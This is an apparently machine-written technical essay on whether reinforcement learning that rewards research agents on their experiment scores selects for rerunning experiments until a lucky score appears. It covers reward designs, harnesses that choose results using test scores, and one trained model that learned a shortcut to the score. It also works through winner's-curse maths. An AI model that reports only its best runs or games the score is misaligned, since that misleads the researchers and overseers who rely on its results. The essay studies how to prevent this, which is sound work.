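# Whether reinforcement learning on experiment results selects for rerunning until lucky

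## Training an agent on the results of its own experiments

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. A research agent is a language model that carries out experiments, most often in machine learning, using tools to write code, run it and read the output. Since 2025, several groups have trained research agents with reinforcement learning, using the scores from the agents' experiments as the reward.

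An agent trained on the results of its own experiments can get more reward by finding a better method. In some set-ups, it can also get more reward by repeating one experiment unchanged and keeping the highest score, because the same experiment rarely gives exactly the same score twice. This is *rerunning until lucky*, which raises the score without changing the method. Whether training would strengthen the habit depends on details of the set-up, such as which score counts, how much luck adds, what resources a run uses, and how the training algorithm assigns credit to the agent's decisions.

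### One episode

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set-up in which the agent starts each episode with a description of a dataset and a goal, such as classifying photographs of road damage. The agent proposes an approach, writes the code and runs it. The environment (the software around the agent) returns the program's output, which may be an error message or an intermediate score. The agent reads the output and runs the code again, with or without changes. It has at most 20 turns, and each run can take at most 90 seconds. The agent then submits its work and receives a reward only after a scoring program has checked the submission against answers the agent has never seen.

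As a running example, suppose that after a few turns the agent has a method with a true score of 70 out of 100. A *run* is one execution of an experiment, which returns one score, and the true score is the average over very many runs. The scores of individual runs scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is the run-to-run noise, σ. If the scatter is bell-shaped, about two runs in three score between 69 and 71, and about one in six scores above 71. Suppose the first run returns 69.4. The agent could try another idea, submit what it has, or use one turn to run the same code again, which has a 73% chance of returning a higher score.

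The final score alone does not show how many runs came before it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluates seven frontier models on 36 long research tasks, makes a related complaint about benchmarks in general: they mostly score agents by one final number, even though the agents work through long cycles of experiment and refinement.

### What training does to the agent

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. For a language model the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next step given everything that has happened so far. Training changes the model's parameters, θ, so as to raise the expected reward, J(θ). The usual tool is the *policy gradient*, which estimates the direction in which to move the parameters. In the form that Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) give in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, with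 slightly different symbols, it is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\;\hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history up to that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave the action. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in parameters that would make this action more likely. The last factor, $\hat{A}_t$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the episode went than a baseline, such as the usual reward on the task. Training therefore makes actions from better-than-usual episodes more likely and those from worse-than-usual episodes less likely, in proportion to the margin.

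An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a framework for training agents, notes that in many real-world settings this is the only reward available. Training then treats rerunning the code like any other action. If the usual reward is 70 and an episode with two reruns earns 71.2, the advantage is +1.2, and the simplest version of the method reinforces every action in the episode equally, including the good idea, the bug fix and the reruns. The next such episode may earn 69.1, and its advantage of −0.9 would discourage its actions. Over thousands of episodes these chance differences largely cancel, so a habit becomes more common if episodes that contain it earn more, on average, than comparable episodes without it.

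### Systems that learn from experiment scores

Researchers have already trained models in this way. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The reward was the score its solution earned on the test data. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, which a separate automated system turned into code and ran. The reward was accuracy on validation data (data kept aside for checking) in one task and the reciprocal of the validation loss in a second. Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 848 synthetic tasks, with fixed bonuses for a valid submission and for each performance threshold the final score passed.

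Some systems of this kind don't let the agent choose to rerun an experiment. An episode in Yang and colleagues' system consists mainly of one generated program, and an episode in Si and colleagues' system consists mainly of one proposed idea, so the agent has no later turn in which to run the same experiment again. A single program can still loop over ten seeds and keep the best result. Zhou and colleagues' agents do have later turns in which they can rerun an experiment.

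### Why an unchanged experiment gives different scores

When a model is trained, the network's starting values and the order of the data are random. A *seed* is the number that fixes these choices, and a new seed gives the same method a slightly different score.

Changing only the random seed can shift a score by several points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building five further training corpora to raise a disappointing accuracy. They then retrained one configuration with three different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst seed was larger than any of the differences they had been interpreting between corpora and recipes. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a similar effect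 on standard language-understanding tasks, where the standard deviation of accuracy over five seeds reached a little over 4 points. No seed did well on every task, so a good seed on one task seems to be luck rather than a setting that an agent could learn and reuse.

A model's score also varies within a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models of a billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. On benchmarks where scores varied a lot across these models, they also varied a lot between *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training. On one set of science questions, the scores of a billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. The best checkpoint's score is therefore partly luck, even without a rerun. One of Si and colleagues' two tasks always uses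 the best score in this way, because its metric is the highest validation accuracy reached at any time during the run.

Scores can vary even when the random seed is fixed, because hardware also adds noise. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, made language models always choose the most probable next word, which should remove all chance from the answers. They varied the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. Across the twelve combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 1 point on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and about 9 points on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c), and these settings affect the order of the additions.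 When two words are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model chooses, and the text that follows then changes too. Computing in 32-bit precision removed nearly all of the variation.

The contrast between those two benchmarks comes mostly from their size. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) notes that one question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds on such small sets. Its repeated evaluations on MATH500 mostly gave standard deviations of about 1 point or less, so σ = 1 in the running example is realistic for a test set of several hundred questions. That value would be optimistic for the synthetic tasks of Zhou and colleagues, which have 50 to 200 examples altogether. If 40 of them form the hidden test set, each is worth 2.5 points.

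However, rerunning cannot exploit every kind of error. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds, but states that these exclude the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of test items. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put that uncertainty at about ±3.4 points for their 1,000 questions. With a fixed test set, this error is the same in every repetition, so an agent that repeats an unchanged experiment redraws only the variation between runs (σ).

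Where no automatic metric exists, developers often have another language model grade the work, and these judges are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on a benchmark of open-ended conversations, and its self-agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports 0.92 to 0.99 on the same benchmark and scale for fourteen judges. The improvement probably depends at least as much on how the question is posed as on newer models, since a small Qwen 3 model is among the fourteen and has the highest figure. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) train an agent called Faraday on a judge's scores and average three judgments of every attempt to reduce this noise.

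### Rerunning until lucky and replication

Suppose the agent runs the 70-point method five times and gets 69.1, 70.4, 71.3, 69.6 and 70.1. If it reports all five scores, or their mean of 70.1, it has carried out a *replication*, and readers learn more about the method. If it reports only 71.3, it has rerun until lucky. The code, seeds and computing cost are the same in both cases, and only the report differs. An auditor therefore can't tell which happened from the launch log alone and has to compare it with the submission.

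Replication is good practice, and it takes many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs per method, n, needed to detect a true difference Δ between two methods:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 1 and a true improvement of 1 point, n is 21 for each of the two methods. An honest agent therefore has good reason to repeat experiments more often than most researchers have the resources to, and training that simply discouraged repeats would discourage this too. Faraday provides a small example of legitimate repetition. When it reproduced a figure showing how prediction error falls with more training data, it repeated each setting five times and reported the spread, whereas the best attempt by a competing agent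 used one seed per setting and reported no uncertainty.

### Selection without intention

The policy gradient reinforces actions according to their reward, whatever the agent's motives. An agent may launch the same code again because it was unsure of the result, or because it lost track of what it had already tried. If such episodes receive more reward than usual, the launches become more frequent, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone. Yang and colleagues saw a similar drift in a task that involved picking out the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment. Training converged on a program that coded the task's own scoring formula and searched the test input for the best-scoring phrase, without any machine learning. It seems far-fetched to attribute a scheme to a 3-billion-parameter model, and training made the shortcut common because it received high reward.

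One harm of inflated scores would be to the research record, where noise is already a problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated a family of models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics benchmarks, and found no statistically significant improvement over the model they were trained from. This doesn't show that anyone reran evaluations until they got lucky, since a single lucky evaluation is enough to produce such a result. But an agent that had learned to rerun until lucky would produce such results routinely.

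A lucky score can also affect the next round of training. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, store their agent's past programs, select the best by score minus a penalty for running time, and put a selected program into a later prompt that asks the agent to improve on its score. In the running example, such a store would rank a lucky 71.3 from the 70-point method above a method with a true score of 71 whose only run scored 70.8, if both took equally long. Later attempts would then build on the weaker method, and rerunning it unchanged would look like a step backwards.

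## Which score the reward reads, and who picks it

Rerunning an unchanged experiment raises the expected reward only if the highest score is kept. An auditor of a training set-up can therefore start by checking which of the agent's scores becomes the reward, and who or what chooses it. The chooser could be the agent, the *harness* (the software that runs the agent and stores its results), or the scorer (the program or people that compute the reward).

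### Five readings of the same four runs

Suppose the agent runs its 70-point method four times and gets 70.1, 69.4, 71.2 and 69.8. There are at least five ways to turn these runs into a reward.

| Score used as the reward | Reward after four runs | Who picks | Does a further rerun raise the expected reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score the agent reports | 71.2 if it reports its best run | Agent | Yes, if it reports its best run |
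| Best entry on a leaderboard | 71.2 | Harness | Yes |
| Last submission | 69.8 | Agent, if it sees its scores and decides when to stop | Only after a below-average score |
| Mean of all logged runs | 70.1 | Nobody, if the log is complete | No |
| Mean of fresh runs | About 70 | Nobody; the scorer makes the runs and averages them | No |

If the reward is the score in the agent's own report, the agent can report 71.2 and leave out its other scores. A fifth run has a 12% chance of beating 71.2 and can't lower the reward, because the agent can still report 71.2 if the run fails. An agent that reports the mean gains nothing on average from a fifth run and earns 1.1 points less for the same work. This reward would therefore discourage honest replication as well as encourage reruns.

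A leaderboard that keeps each entrant's best score has the same effect, even if the agent openly submits all four runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who entered both copies and published only the better one would have gained several places without improving the model.

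A score selected for being the highest is too high on average, a bias known as the *winner's curse*. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds this bias at the top of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where first place is close to a three-way tie. In resampled results, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of cases and the third-ranked model in 26.4%.

If only the last submission counts, resubmitting discards a lucky score. An agent that can't see its scores gains nothing by resubmitting, because every submission has the same expected score of 70. But an agent that sees each score can still pick by choosing when to stop. Suppose it may submit twice and resubmits only if the first score is below 70. Half the time it keeps the first score, which then averages 70.8, and half the time it resubmits and averages 70, so its expected score is 70.4. Always keeping the better of two scores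 would average 70.6, so the last-submission rule leaves most of the advantage of picking.

If the reward is the mean of all logged runs, a fifth run is about as likely to lower it as to raise it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, works roughly this way. Its rules, in the *modded nanogpt* repository, require a mean validation loss of 3.28 or less, with enough run logs to establish it at p < 0.01. Extra runs are legitimate here because they reduce the uncertainty around the mean, which helps confirm a method that really meets the target.

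Rewarding the mean of the logged runs has two weaknesses. If the agent decides which runs enter the log, it can still pick the best ones. It can also stop as soon as the mean looks good. The two-submission agent above would expect 70.2 if the reward were the mean of its runs. Fixing the number of runs in advance removes the advantage of stopping early. The mean should also cover only runs of the submitted method, since otherwise every failed idea would lower the reward and the agent would learn not to explore.

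Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows coding agents working under such a rule. Their results had to pass a statistical test intended to prevent "seed hacking". The agents made about 10,000 runs in roughly 14,000 GPU-hours, and one of their leading results was based on 31 runs. In one log, an agent judged that trying a new seed for a setting that had not passed the test would be a lottery, and moved on. Nobody trained the agents on these results, so this is evidence about how agents respond to a stated rule, not about what a reward would select for.

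Fresh runs are the cleanest of the five readings. After the agent has finished, the scorer runs the submitted method again with new seeds. The 71.2 then doesn't affect the reward, and the expected reward is 70 whether the agent made one run or forty. One fresh run is enough to remove the incentive to rerun until lucky, and additional fresh runs only make the reward less noisy.

### When the harness keeps the maximum

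The software around an agent can cherry-pick results even if the agent doesn't try to. Yang and colleagues compared their trained model with larger models running in AIDE, a harness that stores the best solution found so far and submits it for evaluation. Each additional attempt in such a harness is another chance to replace the stored solution with a better one.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two such systems choose. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 automate whole research projects, and each has an internal step that compares finished experiments and selects one to develop or report. For each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores gave the same ranking. They reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst validation score had the best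 test score. Each system chose 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate that was worst on validation. After the reversal, it chose that candidate 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore using test scores to choose what to report, although the test set should be used only for a final check.

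The candidates were different experiments, not reruns, and the study involved no training. Still, a step that selects on test scores this way would presumably be just as likely to pick a lucky rerun. An agent trained inside such a system would only have to learn to supply more candidates, not to report selectively.

The finished paper gives an auditor little help. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of which contained it. From the paper alone, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 70%, but it still missed a third of the cases and wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects.

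In other set-ups the harness inflates only the feedback. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that speed up scientific programs. In its experiments, the agent could call a tool while working that reported the fastest of five timed runs. The final grade used different inputs, drawn with a seed the agent could not read. A lucky timing could mislead the agent about its progress without counting towards the grade.

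### Paying for a score and paying for a record

Some training setups give a separate reward for every submission. In that case, it matters whether the reward is for the score itself or for beating the previous best.

If each program gets its own score, as in Yang and colleagues' system, an agent that resubmits the 70-point method gets a new score that averages 70. Its advantage over a usual reward of 70 is zero on average, so resubmitting adds nothing. This assumes that training treats each submission separately. If an episode's reward were the sum of its submissions' scores, every further submission would increase the reward, whether or not its score was lucky.

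A bonus for beating the record can reward rerunning an unchanged program. Suppose a submission earns its score plus 0.5 if it beats every earlier submission, and the best score so far is 71.2, from the 70-point method. If the agent resubmits the same program and the program does not fix its own seed, it has a 12% chance of earning the bonus, which adds 0.06 to its expected reward. This gain shrinks as the record rises but never becomes negative.

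A fixed bonus for a record has a further drawback, which is that its value doesn't depend on the size of the noise. Among identical runs, the nth is the best so far with probability 1/n. Four runs therefore set, on average,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4}\approx 1.08$$

records after the first run. This holds whether σ is 1 point or 0.01 points, as long as scores don't tie. An agent could earn such bonuses from differences too small for anyone to care about.

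Requiring a minimum margin fixes most of this. With σ = 1, a second run beats the first half the time, but by 2 points or more only 8% of the time. Parameter Golf, an OpenAI competition for training small language models, has such a rule. Under its guide to record submissions, a new record must improve on the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction loss), with enough run logs to show the improvement at p < 0.01. Trying out seeds by brute force may lead to disqualification under the same guide.

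Even if score rewards are safer, rewarding records can make sense because research often needs one excellent result more than a high average. Si and colleagues rewarded each idea with its own score. Over 40 rounds of training, the average accuracy on one task rose from 25% to 34%, but the best score per round showed no upward trend. On their other task, training made the model repeat itself. In the first round, 51 of 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, and by the last round 119 were.

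*Frontis-MA1* (2026) presents a model trained with more weight on the highest-scoring programs, on the grounds that evaluations of this kind reward the best program found. This weighting also favours noisy methods. If the weight grows exponentially, by a factor of e for each point, a method with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1 gets the same average weight as a noise-free method that always scores 70.5. The weighting alone doesn't reward rerunning, because each new submission of the same method has the same expected weight, but it does give lucky scores more influence on what the model learns.

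A compromise is to reward each run for its improvement over the previous one, and *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) uses a normalised version of this difference. With plain differences, the last three of the four runs would receive rewards of −0.7, +1.8 and −1.4. These add up to −0.3, the last score minus the first. Repeated runs therefore gain nothing on average if the agent can't choose when to stop. But a rerun after an unlucky 69.4 has an expected reward of +0.6, so an agent that reruns only after bad scores would gain.

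### Recipe and artifact

The 71.2, treated so far as pure luck, may be genuine in one sense. Each run of the 70-point method produces a different trained model. The model from the third run may be better than the other three, and would then score above 70 on new test questions too. That would be an improvement in the *artifact*, the particular model that one run produced, but not in the *recipe*, the method as described or coded, because anyone who follows the recipe with a new seed should still expect 70.

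Whether choosing the third run is a fault therefore depends on the purpose of the task. A company that needs one model to deploy is right to train four and keep the one that performs best on validation data. But the same choice misleads a reader who wants to know whether the method works. The source of the noise determines how much of a lucky score reflects a better model and how much reflects measurement error.

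Many benchmarks score the artifact an agent submits. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent has 24 hours on one GPU to train a model and submit a file of predictions, which the scorer compares with hidden answers. In such a task, rerunning training and keeping the model that does best on validation data can yield a model that really does score better on the hidden answers. Reinforcement learning on that score would then reinforce reruns because they improve the submitted model, which the task's designer may accept. It becomes a problem if the agent carries the habit over to tasks where it must report a finding about a method.

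A similar gap exists between an idea and the code that implements it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write programs from fixed descriptions of ideas, such as a way of filtering the input features. The study covers 3,048 implementation attempts on 31 tabular classification tasks. In a secondary comparison, planned in advance and run on 18 of the tasks, agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas. The researchers chose the idea with the best average score on development data and kept its highest-scoring program. They then used separate data to compare this program with twelve new implementations of the same idea.

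When agents worked under tight limits, the selected code improved on the baseline by 0.48 accuracy points, but fresh implementations of its idea improved on it by only 0.10. When agents worked in a longer editing session, the figures were 0.80 and 0.35. The selected code therefore beat the fresh implementations by 0.38 points in the first setting (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points in the second (0.05 to 1.12), so most of the apparent gain came from the specific code rather than the idea.

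A few tasks account for much of this effect. The median difference per task was only about 0.03 points in the first setting and 0.02 in the second. When Ning and colleagues kept only programs that a language-model judge considered faithful to the description, the difference in the second setting was 0.33 points, and it fell to 0.01 when they left out a single task. Part of the overall difference also comes from failed programs, because the fresh average includes a penalty for code that didn't run. Code selection can therefore exaggerate an idea's merit considerably, but it barely did so on a typical task of this kind.

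Between 69% and 83% of the programs that completed all their runs had exactly the same accuracy with each of three seeds, so rerunning them would usually have gained nothing. Most of the variation came from writing the code again. An agent could therefore get several scores for one idea without running the same file twice, and a check of the log that looks only for identical code would miss this.

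### Fresh-run scoring in practice

Contest organisers have used fresh runs for years. OpenAI's *retro contest results* describes an early example, a competition to train agents that play Sonic video games. After submissions closed, OpenAI tested the latest entry from each of the top ten contestants on 11 new levels, three times each with different seeds. The ranking changed, but luck may not explain all of the change, because entries that fit the old levels too closely would also do worse on new ones.

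OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the organisers reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard. This was feasible because the rules cap training and evaluation at ten minutes each on eight GPUs, so one reproduction takes at most 2.7 GPU-hours.

Entrants who expect fresh runs can prepare differently. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026) is the winner's account of a robotics challenge that ranks each team's most recent valid upload. The organisers rerun the top entries on unpublished seeds before giving awards. The winner made every decision on new random seeds, with hundreds of simulated trials per task for each comparison, and used the official seeds only as a final check. This was easy because simulated trials took few resources.

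Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a similar check into a research agent for spacecraft control. A language model proposes settings for training a controller, runs the training and reads the score. The harness rejects any configuration it has tried before, although the agent could still get a new score by making a negligible change to one setting. When the search ends, the harness reruns the top few configurations on ten fresh seeds each and reports the mean. It accepts a result only if the mean beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the baseline's noise.

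The check changed which configuration won on both of the paper's problems. In a docking task, where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten fresh seeds. A configuration with a larger network replaced it, averaging 0.38. In a rendezvous task, the best single run missed the target by 0.094 metres, and the configuration that replaced it missed by an average of 0.101 metres.

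Comparing reseeded means exposed the lucky docking run. The run would have passed the two-standard-deviation test, because the baseline scored 8.45 with a standard deviation of 1.55, and a mean of 0.61 is well over two standard deviations below that. Passing a threshold set against a weak baseline shows that the agent has achieved something, but not which of two good candidates is better.

The docking search took 23 experiments, and the check needed 30 runs, ten to measure the baseline's noise and ten for each of the two networks. The rendezvous search took 57 experiments, and its check also needed at least 30 runs. This much checking seems reasonable for a result that someone will publish or use in flight.

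Fresh runs take more compute when they serve as the training reward, because every episode needs them. Si and colleagues' system already works this way, running each proposed idea once. On their language-model pre-training task, each round of training ran up to 128 ideas for 25 minutes on eight GPUs each. That is about 430 GPU-hours per round, or 29,000 over 68 rounds. Scoring each idea on four runs would have raised the total to about 116,000. One fresh run per idea is enough for a designer who only wants to remove the incentive to rerun.

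### Gaps that fresh runs leave

Rerunning a submission gives an independent result only if the scorer sets the seed. In the contest that *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) describes, the maintainers rerun every team's training script and draw new seeds for the games, but each script sets its own training seed. A team could try a hundred training seeds, write the best one into its script and have the maintainers reproduce the lucky model. This is fair if the contest is meant to find the best player, since that model really does play better. But if the contest is meant to compare training methods, the rerun no longer tests the method, because the seed has become part of the submission.

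The mean over a few fresh seeds is also still noisy. With σ = 1, the mean of three fresh runs has a standard deviation of 0.58 points, and the mean of ten has one of 0.32. This noise doesn't favour reruns as long as the reward uses one submission, but it makes the results of the fresh runs harder to interpret. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) rescored the three finalists of each of two search methods on ten fresh seeds per task, after a search that had used three. All three finalists of the method that concentrates on promising candidates lost between 0.10 and 0.18 on a scale where the best had scored 0.71, while all three finalists of a purely random search gained. The winner's curse could explain the losses but can't by itself explain the gains, and the paper notes that the new set of seeds may have differed from the old one.

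Repeated submission is the more serious gap, because it lets an agent count only its best score again. An agent that may submit four times, with one fresh run each time, and keep the best result gains as much as one that reruns in private and reports its best score. With the 70-point method, it would score about 71.0 on average. Averaging ten fresh runs per submission would reduce this to about 70.3. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a coding contest with this structure, where teams may submit once a day and one official score varies with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks out of 58. A team that resubmitted the same agent daily for a week would probably see a best score a task or two above its average.

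The same problem arises when a system keeps testing new versions of itself on one benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) counts false improvements, where such a system adopts a version that is not really better. In three of the study's thirty repetitions, a rule that adopts the best-scoring of several candidates made 35 changes, of which 6 were false improvements. A stricter rule, designed for repeated use of a benchmark, made 10 changes in the same three repetitions, and none were false. Over all thirty, the two rules ended with almost the same true improvement, 7.04 and 7.02 points. The false improvements reduced performance little, but anyone who read the first system's log to learn which changes had worked would have been wrong on roughly one in six of them.

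## How much extra runs add to the expected reward

If the reward is the best of several scores, rerunning an unchanged experiment raises the expected reward by an amount that depends on the number of runs and the run-to-run noise. Reruns also take compute and time, but ignoring this at first gives an upper limit on how much they can add to the expected reward.

### The best of several graded scores

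Each score in the running example has the form 70 + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The run with the largest Z has the highest score. For a method with true score μ, the best of n runs therefore has the expected score

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma\kappa_n, \qquad \kappa_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

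Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. The integral averages z, weighting each value by how likely one of the n draws is to land there while the others fall below it. The result, κₙ, is the *expected-maximum factor*, the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n independent normal draws exceeds the mean.

| Runs (n) | κₙ | Expected best score (μ = 70, σ = 1) | Added by the last run |
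|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 71.03 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 71.42 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 71.77 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.51 | 0.004 |

The first rerun adds more than half a standard deviation to the expected reward, and the gain from later ones falls quickly. An eighth run beats the previous seven only one time in eight, and then by 0.57 points on average. A common approximation for κₙ, √(2 ln n), is too high for so few runs. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four draws, where the correct value is 1.03.

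By contrast, the gain is proportional to the noise, so doubling σ doubles the gain at every n. Keeping the maximum therefore also favours noisy methods, as Ning and colleagues note in their derivation of the same formula. Suppose the agent can choose between the 70-point method with σ = 1 and a better, steadier method with a true score of 70.5 and σ = 0.2. With one run each, the better method's expected score is half a point higher. With three runs each, the worse method has the higher expected maximum (70.85 against 70.67), and with eight it leads by 0.64.

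### Pass marks

Some rewards pay a fixed amount for reaching a mark, like the threshold bonuses in Zhou and colleagues' system. If a single run of an unchanged method reaches the mark with probability p, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each run has a p = 5% chance of passing, at least one run passes 40% of the time in a set of ten and 64% of the time in a set of twenty. A significance test at the 5% level gives a change with no effect this same 5% chance of passing. An agent that can repeat the whole test and report only a success therefore has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if the change has no effect.

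The gain from extra runs depends heavily on how far the method is from the mark. If the mark is 71, one run of the 70-point method passes 16% of the time and four runs pass 50% of the time. To reach 50% with a single run, the agent would need a method that is a full point better. If the mark is 73, even ten runs pass only 1.3% of the time. If it is 68, one run already passes 98% of the time, so extra runs can add almost nothing. Rerunning therefore helps most when the method is just below the mark. The advantage over a single run is largest at about a third of a standard deviation below the mark for four runs, and at about one standard deviation below for twenty runs.

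If the agent earns a bonus for beating the record, each success raises the score it needs to earn the bonus again. Another lucky run can often beat the record if the agent's own method set it, but hardly ever if a much better method did.

The formula holds for one task at a time, so putting an average pass rate into it gives the wrong answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have solved 88% of them within five attempts. The actual figure was 52.9%, because its chances differed greatly from task to task. In an extreme case, from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, five attempts raised the share of solved tasks from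 87.2% to only 88.0%, because the agent solved 42 of the 50 tasks every time and six never.

The gain from extra runs also depends on whether the agent can pick the best attempt at each task or only the best complete run. For Bjarnason and colleagues' agent that scored 34.4%, complete runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the best of five would score about 1.7 points above the average. Picking the best attempt at each task added 18.5 points.

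### How much of the gain is real

To divide a lucky score between a better model and a lucky measurement, suppose the noise has two independent parts. The lasting part, with standard deviation σ_L, belongs to the model that the run produced and would show up again on new test questions. The measurement part, σ_M, comes from the scoring and would not. Then σ² = σ_L² + σ_M², and if both parts are normal, the best run's lead divides between them in proportion to their variances:

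$$\text{reported gain}=\sigma\kappa_n,\qquad \text{artifact's real gain}=\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma}\,\kappa_n,\qquad \text{recipe's gain}=0$$

With 0.7 points of each kind of noise and eight runs, the agent reports a gain of 1.41 points, although the recipe has not improved. The selected model is really 0.70 points better than an average one. The other 0.70 points are the winner's curse and would on average disappear in a test on new questions.

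The part of a lucky run's gain that carries over to new data can be tiny. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. With the longest training, accuracy on the test pictures had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across runs, but accuracy on all pictures of the same kind had a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points. Jordan also split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so picking the best run would have been nearly useless.

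When training was shorter, however, most of the variation between runs was probably lasting. After four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and independent errors on individual pictures could account for only 0.22. Jordan also found lasting differences when fine-tuning BERT-large, an older language model that sometimes trains badly. Agents under tight time limits often train models briefly, so more of the advantage in their lucky runs may be real than it would be for a fully trained network.

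Rewriting the code also produces lasting differences. In Ning and colleagues' study, much of the difference in score between programs written for the same idea persisted on new data, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 between the original and new scores. If both sets of scores are about equally noisy, roughly 60% of the variance between such programs is lasting.

### Measuring σ before training

A designer can measure σ without doing any reinforcement learning. They can take a method of the kind the agent would submit, freeze its code, and run it repeatedly in the training environment with new seeds but the same hardware, time limit and test set. The standard deviation of the scores estimates σ. The designer needs to do this for more than one task because the noise differs greatly between tasks.

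Three runs, the usual number in published work, give only a rough estimate of σ. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with thirty it is 0.8 to 1.3 times.

Results for individual questions give a better estimate from the same runs, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends. If a run's errors on different questions are independent, the noise in the average over N questions is

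$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

where pᵢ is the share of runs that answer question i correctly. For Jordan's fully trained networks, this formula predicts 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. A much larger observed value, as after short training, means that some runs are better than others across many questions, which is a sign of lasting differences.

Before the first run, the same formula gives an upper limit of √(p(1 − p)/N) on the noise from independent errors, where p is the average accuracy and N is the number of questions. At 70% accuracy, the limit is 2.0 percentage points for 500 questions and 7.2 for 40. Lasting differences between runs can push σ above this limit.

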